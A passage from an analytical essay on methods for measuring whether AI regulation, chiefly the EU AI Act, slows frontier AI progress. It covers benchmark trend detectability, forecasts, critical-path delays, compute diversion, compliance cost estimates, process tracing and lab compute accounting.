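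Others question whether Anthropic's new pace is a steeper slope. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos followed by the old rate of progress, but argues that the internal models rule this out. Including them raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times to 1.9. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a reader who replotted METR's graph found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep also fits the data quite well. In the equation, some of what METR counts as d may therefore belong to c. The two fits differ little after a few months but imply quite different levels of capability after a few years.

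### The smallest slowdown the data could show

Suppose none of these other changes had happened and the true trend was a straight line. The scores would still scatter around it, and a study could miss a real slowdown for that reason alone. The minimum detectable effect for a change in slope, using the same multiplier of 2.8 as for the GDPR study of venture capital, is

minimum detectable effect = 2.8 × scatter ÷ √(sum of squared distances of the release dates from their average)

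If the slope before a rule is 15 points a year, releases typically scatter 2 points around the line, and eight releases are spread evenly over the rule's first year, the squared distances of the eight dates from their average, in years, add up to 0.86. The standard error of the new slope is then 2 ÷ √0.86, or about 2.2 points a year, and the minimum detectable effect is about 6 points a year, which is 40% of the original slope. A rule that slowed the frontier by a quarter, putting it three months behind after the first year, would usually go undetected.

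That calculation treats the old slope as known exactly. If the researcher has to estimate it from an equally short record, both slopes contribute error and the minimum detectable effect grows by a factor of √2, to 57%. More data would change the figures as follows:

| Data after the rule | Scatter | Smallest detectable slowdown, old slope known | Old slope estimated from equal data |
|---|---|---|---|
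| 8 releases in 1 year | 2 points | 40% | 57% |
| 16 releases in 1 year | 2 points | 30% | 43% |
| 8 releases in 1 year | 1.2 points | 24% | 34% |
| 16 releases in 2 years | 2 points | 15% | 21% |
| 24 releases in 3 years | 2 points | 8% | 12% |

Waiting longer lowers the threshold much more than counting extra models. Doubling the number of releases within one year lowers it from 40% to 30%, while tracking releases at the original rate for a second year lowers it from 40% to 15%. A longer record gives a more precise estimate of the slope because its ends are further apart. But it also leaves more time for a new technique to change the trend, which raises the risk of attributing the change to the wrong cause.

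The scatter of 2 points is an assumption. Epoch AI's thirteen record-setting reasoning models lie closer to their line, typically about 1.2 points away, which would make a slowdown of 24% detectable in the first year if the old slope were known. The table's figures are still somewhat optimistic, because the multiplier should be about 3 rather than 2.8 with so few models, and because the releases are not independent. For example, OpenAI released three versions of GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026, which probably provide little more information about the trend than one version would.

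Using only record-setting models creates another difficulty, because a slowdown produces fewer records and so leaves less data just when the researcher needs more. The summer of 2026 is a small example. No model on Epoch AI's list beat Fable 5 between 9 June and 1 September, and by 27 August the record was 2.5 points below the trend line. Two and a half months without a record was not unusual, but it could have been mistaken for an effect of enforcement, since the Commission had gained its power to enforce the duties less than four weeks earlier. The 90% prediction interval for a new record on 27 August ran from 161.7 to 170.5, which included Fable 5's score of 162.5.

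Other data could help where waiting is impractical. Dating each score from the day the lab finished the model would remove the scatter that release schedules add. If a rule targets one field, such as biological research, progress in that field can be compared with progress in mathematics over the same months, which would subtract the effect of any technique that improves both. The comparison fails if labs respond to the rule by moving researchers from biology to mathematics.

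A study that finds no significant slowdown should state its minimum detectable effect. With one year of data, the finding may mean only that the rule did not cut progress nearly in half.

### Forecasts written down beforehand

A forecast recorded before a rule can replace the extended trend line. Nobody can adjust it after seeing the result, as they could with a curve fitted later, and a forecaster can include changes that a curve cannot, such as a data centre due to open next year. But forecasts of AI progress have often been wrong by more than any plausible effect of regulation.

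A forecast that is too low can hide a slowdown caused by regulation. Mowshowitz reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI progress to speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. METR then estimated a factor of about 1.9 for Anthropic. If a rule had cut the company's progress by a quarter, to about 1.4 times the old pace, progress would still have exceeded Greenblatt's forecast, and the rule would have looked harmless or helpful. Averaging several forecasters' predictions would not have corrected this, because they all missed the same development.

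Other forecasts look too high, at least on some measures. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very fast progress, predicted how the length of tasks that AI could complete would grow. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares these predictions with data from inside OpenAI and Google on real research work. At an 80% success rate, the predicted task lengths were 111 times those at OpenAI and 114 times those at Google.

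A factor of 111 is almost seven doublings, or about two years of progress if task length doubles every 3.5 months. A researcher using *AI 2027* as the baseline could therefore blame regulation for a two-year delay. Much of that gap may come from the measure, because real research is messier than the benchmark tasks behind most forecasts of task length. Mowshowitz looks at the speed-up in AI research instead and puts actual progress several months ahead of the same scenario. A forecast needs a specified measure, date and scoring method to serve as a baseline.

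Epoch AI's trend line meets that standard and comes with an error range. It uses models released up to June 2026, before the Commission could enforce the duties. Extended to 1 January 2027, the line reaches 170, with a 90% interval from 166.2 to 176.4 for the next record-setting model. The line rises 5.9 points between 2 August and that date. A new record would have to be 3.7 points below the line to fall outside the interval, so enforcement would have to cut progress by about 63% from its first day. In November, Epoch AI changed how it calculates the index, so a fair test would also have to recompute the forecast on the new version.

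Forecasters usually know that a rule is coming. A prediction made in July 2025 for the following summer already allowed for the EU's duties, so the difference between that prediction and the outcome does not measure the duties' effect. Researchers can instead ask for two forecasts, one with the rule and one without. Suppose forecasters expect a score of 165 without a rule and 163 with it, which means they expect the rule to lower the score by 2 points. If the actual score is 160, the other 3 points could mean that the rule lowered the score more than they expected or that they misjudged AI progress in general. If their past forecasts were typically wrong by 4 points, misjudging AI progress is enough to explain the 3 points.

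AI labs probably already have the best forecasts for this purpose. METR reported that Anthropic gave it access to forecasts of a future model's results, along with data on pretraining, reinforcement learning and the compute used for each. A lab can record when it expects to finish a model and how well it expects the model to perform under its current plans. If a rule later takes staff or chips away from the project, the lab can compare the actual date and score with the forecast and check which of the plan's assumptions failed. Anthropic redacted its forecasts from the public version of METR's report.

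## Measuring the time and resources a rule takes inside a lab

A trend line can miss a slowdown of a third or more in its first year, and many rules probably slow labs by much less than that. Researchers can estimate smaller effects by adding up the effects of a rule's individual requirements. For each requirement, they find out how many people, how much computing power and how many days it takes, and whether the next model has to wait for it. This bottom-up method does not require a comparison country, but it relies on information that labs rarely publish and misses any burden the researcher did not think to list.

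### The critical path

In project management, the critical path is the chain of tasks, each dependent on the one before, that determines when a project finishes. Extra work delays the project only if it makes this chain longer.

Suppose the hypothetical Californian lab spends 60 days of each 180-day cycle preparing data and running small experiments, and the other 120 training the model. A law requires 30 days of testing before release. If the lab prepares its next model while testers examine the finished one, the testing delays the release by 30 days, but the next training run still starts on time.

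A stricter law might forbid the next run until the tests are complete. Even then, only testing that outlasts the preparation causes a delay:

delay to the next run = testing days − preparation days (or zero, if preparation takes longer)

Testing for 30 days still causes no delay. Testing for 90 days causes a 30-day delay, so each cycle takes 210 days instead of 180 and progress slows by 14%.

The table applies this reasoning to a list of duties, with invented figures for each model.

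| Duty | Staff time | Research compute | Does the next run wait? | Delay to the next run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document the model | 3 people for 40 days | none | No | 0 |
| Test for dangerous abilities | 10 people for 30 days | 2% | No | 0 |
| Support outside testers | 2 people for 20 days | 1% | No | 0 |
| Review risks before training | 4 people for 10 days | none | Yes | 10 days |

The risk review takes only 40 of the 500 working days but causes the whole delay. It lengthens the cycle to 190 days, which slows progress by about 5%. A researcher who counted only staff time would have thought it one of the least demanding duties on the list.

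The EU AI Act has one duty that can apply before a large training run starts. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*, a developer should estimate the model's training compute beforehand and notify the Commission if it meets the threshold for systemic risk. This should take little time because the lab does not need permission to begin.

The critical path can change as other work gets faster. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* predicts that human review will become the bottleneck in AI development if people cannot review code as quickly as Claude writes it. A 10-day wait slows progress by about 5% when added to a 180-day cycle, but by 10% when added to a 90-day cycle.

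### From diverted compute to slower progress

Duties outside the critical path can still slow a lab by taking chips and staff away from research. In the table, testing uses 3% of research compute. Suppose that progress rises half as fast in proportion as compute, so that 2% more compute brings about 1% more progress. Economists would call this an elasticity of 0.5. Then

slowdown = 1 − (1 − share of compute diverted)^elasticity

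which gives 1 − 0.97^0.5, or about 1.5%. At 15 ECI points a year, the lab loses 0.2 points, or five and a half days of progress. Extrapolating a trend could not detect a loss that small.

The elasticity is the weakest part of the calculation. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which

software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

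An exponent of 0.45 is close to the assumed 0.5, but it is a modelling choice, and the right value probably differs between labs. Research needs both ideas and the compute to test them, so a lab with far more ideas than chips could lose nearly the full 3%, while a lab with spare chips might lose almost nothing.

| Research compute diverted | Elasticity 0.25 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
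| 1% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 1% |
| 3% | 0.8% | 1.5% | 3% |
| 10% | 2.6% | 5.1% | 10% |
| 30% | 8.5% | 16.3% | 30% |

A rule can slow research more by taking staff time than by taking compute. In Greenblatt's model, a rule that takes 5% of research labour and 3% of research compute slows progress by 4.1%, and labour accounts for about two-thirds of that. But labour in this model includes work by AI agents. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that, by Anthropic's own measure, Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Moving 5% of staff to compliance might therefore remove less than 5% of the labour, or more than 5% if those staff chose the experiments.

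The model also covers only better methods, not larger training runs. If methods improve sixfold a year and training compute grows 4.8-fold, as in the earlier comparison with China, methods account for slightly more than half of overall progress. A 1.5% slowdown in methods then slows overall progress by about 0.8%, if the rule doesn't affect the size of training runs.

### Cost estimates for the EU's duties

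*The GPAI Code of Practice* (interface, 2025) lists the AI Act's main duties for the most capable general-purpose models as documentation, safety evaluations and assessments of systemic risk. The most detailed cost estimate, The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), predates the Act's final text. It covers the European Parliament's draft, which The Future Society considered the most demanding version under negotiation.

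For a model trained with 10²⁴ operations, the estimate assumes five extra people working for three months at San Francisco salaries (about €362,500), an outside evaluation (about €101,000), and documentation and quality management (€360,000). Larger models need longer evaluations, but the cost grows much more slowly than the investment.

| Training compute | Investment per model | Compliance cost | Share of investment |
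|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | €61m | €0.8m | 1.34% |
| 10²⁵ | €234m | €1.0m | 0.42% |
| GPT-4, about 2 × 10²⁵ | €457m | €1.0m | 0.22% |
| 10²⁶ | €1,993m | €1.4m | 0.07% |

The Future Society was campaigning for stricter rules, and it chose an investment figure that makes the shares look small because it includes the purchase of chips that a lab can reuse for later models. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimates that training a model at the 10²⁵ threshold costs tens of millions of euros. If training cost €50 million, the same compliance work would come to about 2% instead of 0.42%.

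Official estimates mostly concern high-risk systems. The Future Society took its figure for documentation and quality management from the Commission's 2021 impact assessment of such systems. Germany's Federal Statistical Office estimated in 2024 that compliance for one high-risk system would cost roughly $600,000 at first and $100,000 a year afterwards, according to *How to Comply With the EU’s AI Act*. The code of practice for general-purpose models contains no figure, only the statement that dealing with systemic risk "merits significant investment of time and resources".

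Even a large error in these estimates would make little financial difference to a frontier lab. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing power and related infrastructure between July and September 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. If the true cost were a hundred times The Future Society's highest figure, it would still be less than 2% of that quarter's spending. The same cost would be a much heavier burden for a start-up training a much smaller model.

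A rule's cost is a poor guide to the delay it causes. The Future Society assumes that the internal evaluation of a 10²⁶ model takes 5.3 months. If all of that work came after training and had to finish before release, a rule costing 0.07% of the investment would delay the release by more than five months. Under the draft law, testing was to take place throughout development, so much of the work could have overlapped with training.

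METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had a four-week assessment window. METR's later study of the pace of research at Anthropic took 11 weeks, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Anthropic evidently kept developing models during the assessment, since its charts include new internal models from the same months. Neither outside assessment was a legally required test before release, so these durations indicate how long careful outside work takes, not how long the AI Act delays a model.

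### Testing that labs would have done anyway

A rule's burden includes only the work a lab would not have done without the rule. The Future Society tried to account for this by counting its five people as additions to the testing teams labs already had. Using a lab's total safety budget would greatly overstate the cost of any one law.

The extra work that EU rules require may be mostly independent checking. Axios' *Inside Europe's lessons on AI safety as U.S. rules loom* contrasts the EU's emphasis on several independent verifications with American reliance on internal or industry standards. But some American labs now invite outside evaluators too. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company had committed to stronger outside assessment and signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent evaluators. It would be wrong to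 count the time and resources spent hosting these evaluators as an effect of the AI Act.

Overlapping rules make it harder to tell how much time each one adds. Suppose that European and Californian law both require the same 30-day test, which a lab would not run voluntarily. Repealing either law alone would save no time, but repealing both would save 30 days. Separate studies of the two laws could therefore each correctly find no delay. A study of one law has to state which other laws it assumes will stay in force.

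Asking managers which tests they would drop without the law gives only a rough answer, because they may not know or may want to influence policy. The lab's past behaviour is better evidence. If the lab ran the same tests on models it never intended to release, it probably did not run them because of a law about releases.

### Tracing a single decision

A list of the time and resources a rule is expected to take from a lab doesn't show whether the lab changed a training plan because of the rule. Political scientists use a method called process tracing to investigate particular decisions like this. They work out which records would exist if each possible explanation were true, then look for those records.

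Suppose a lab planned a training run of 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations but carried out one of 0.9 × 10²⁵, just below the EU's threshold for systemic risk. These records would suggest that the law was the reason:

- a dated plan for the larger run, followed by legal advice about the threshold and then a plan for the smaller one
- a budget paper that compares the two sizes and counts the extra duties as a cost of the larger
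- a schedule showing that enough chips were free for the larger run

Other records would count against the idea that the lab reduced the run because of the threshold. They might show that the lab made the cut before anyone there discussed the threshold, after a supplier delivered chips late, or after a trial in which the larger model learned poorly. If the lab also cut another run by a quarter, and that run was far above the threshold, a general shortage of money or chips would be a better explanation.

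If the law caused the cut, someone at the lab must have considered the law before the decision. Checking whether anyone did can rule this explanation out but can't prove it. Political scientists call such a check a hoop test, because the explanation has to pass through it to remain possible. Finding a "smoking gun", such as a memo giving the law as the reason, strongly supports the explanation, but not finding one proves little, because managers may have settled the matter in conversation.

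Suppose a researcher starts with a 30% estimate of the chance that the law caused the cut. A full search of the lab's files would turn up such a memo 60% of the time if the law was the cause and 10% of the time if it was not. Finding the memo raises the estimate to 72%, and finding nothing lowers it to 16%. If the lab withholds half of its files at random, finding nothing lowers the estimate only to 24%.

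The AI Act may create useful dated records, since developers should estimate compute before a large training run. An estimate written before training is better evidence than a later public statement in which the developer blames the law, for the same reasons as with release delays.

If the records show that the law caused the cut, the earlier formula for lost compute converts the cut into time. With training methods improving sixfold a year, the lab needs ln(1.2 ÷ 0.9) ÷ ln 6 = 0.16 years, or about two months, to make up for the lost compute. This estimate covers one decision at one lab, so a researcher would need to trace decisions at several leading labs before applying it to the frontier.

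### Accounts of how labs use compute

The bottom-up calculation depends on how much compute goes to research and how much a rule diverts. Labs began publishing some of this information in 2026. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic called compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research when it released its three measures of AI development on 17 September.

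Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its AI research and development compute from 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). If regulation had caused all of that work, and the compute would otherwise have gone to improving capabilities, an elasticity of 0.5 would give a slowdown of about 3%. This is an upper limit on the effect of diverted compute, and it leaves out staff time and any delays on the critical path. Anthropic cautions that safety research usually needs less compute than frontier training, so safety's share of compute does not measure the whole effort.

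One week of data also cannot show change over time, and shares alone can mislead. If safety work uses 6 of a lab's 100 units of compute and the lab adds 50 units for a large training run, the safety share falls to 4% even though the amount of safety work is the same. To study a rule, researchers would need totals as well as shares, from many weeks before and after the rule.

Financial filings cover longer periods and carry legal penalties for false statements. Anthropic's IPO filing breaks down $8.9 billion of compute spending in the first half of 2026. Most went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers, according to Downing's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Researchers can compare such figures with outside estimates like those in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), which covers research and customer use at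 five leading developers.

Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a much more detailed system in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Each company would log every job on its chips, including who ran it, for how long, with which code and data, and which AI agent started it. The company would convert different chips into a common unit and classify each job by whether it improves capabilities. It would then publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. It would also publish descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects outside capabilities research. An independent auditor would check the result.

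In Dean and Larsen's example, a lab uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research, 21% for serving customers, 4% for classifiers that detect misuse and 4% for other research, while 7% is idle. Data from about a tenth of the customer use feeds into training, so they count 66% as capabilities work. Under an agreed slowdown, that share would fall to 20%.

Dean and Larsen think that robust auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to cheat. They do not think their basic version is strong enough to do this. For example, a lab could run research on chips outside the log or label capabilities research as something else. An error of 6% is small enough to verify the slowdown in their example, since a fall from 66% to 20% would slow progress by about 45% at an elasticity of 0.5. But it is too large to detect the 3% diversion in the earlier calculation.

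A before-and-after comparison cancels out an error only if the error stays constant, and a new rule may change how labs classify their work. Tests for dangerous abilities can also reveal a model's weaknesses, which helps developers train the next one. Dean and Larsen would count work with both uses as capabilities research, but a lab that wanted to show how burdensome a law is would prefer to classify that work as compliance.

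### Evaluators inside the labs

Outside evaluators could check these classifications and examine the plans behind them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, office space and access to internal tools. Their task is to assess risk, but similar access would let a researcher compare training schedules before and after a rule.

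Anthropic cannot veto METR's publications, but it can require redactions in categories set in advance. These include customer data, model architecture details and confidential communications with lawyers, according to InternetUA, a Ukrainian technology site. Redacting legal communications is a particular problem for process tracing, because a lawyer's advice on whether a training plan triggers a legal duty may be the best evidence that the law changed the plan. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted material.

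The amount of redaction varies. METR's report on its early 2026 exercise with four companies noted every redaction important to its conclusions. Redactions in its later study of Anthropic's pace were much heavier, and Anthropic told METR they were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Data on compute and training plans, which are the most important for estimating a rule's effect, are likely to fall under that description.

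Labs also have an interest in what the estimate shows. A lab that opposes a law gains by counting ordinary testing as compliance, while a lab that supports it gains by making the burden look small. Wording can matter even when nothing a lab says is false. In August 2026 Anthropic publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below 2 and that the company thought a higher value plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

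Staff surveys are less reliable than records. METR (2026) reviewed the research and development section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR criticised the report's staff survey for its sample size, framing and lack of detail, and noted that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately. A survey asking researchers how much of their time a law takes would have similar problems. Time sheets and job logs from before the law would be more reliable, especially if they came from both a lab that supported the law and one that opposed it.

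An evaluator could also calculate a rule's effect inside the lab and publish only summary figures, such as the share of research compute diverted and the days added to each training cycle. These would reveal less to competitors than the underlying plans. Readers would still have to trust the evaluator's judgement about what the lab would have done without the rule.
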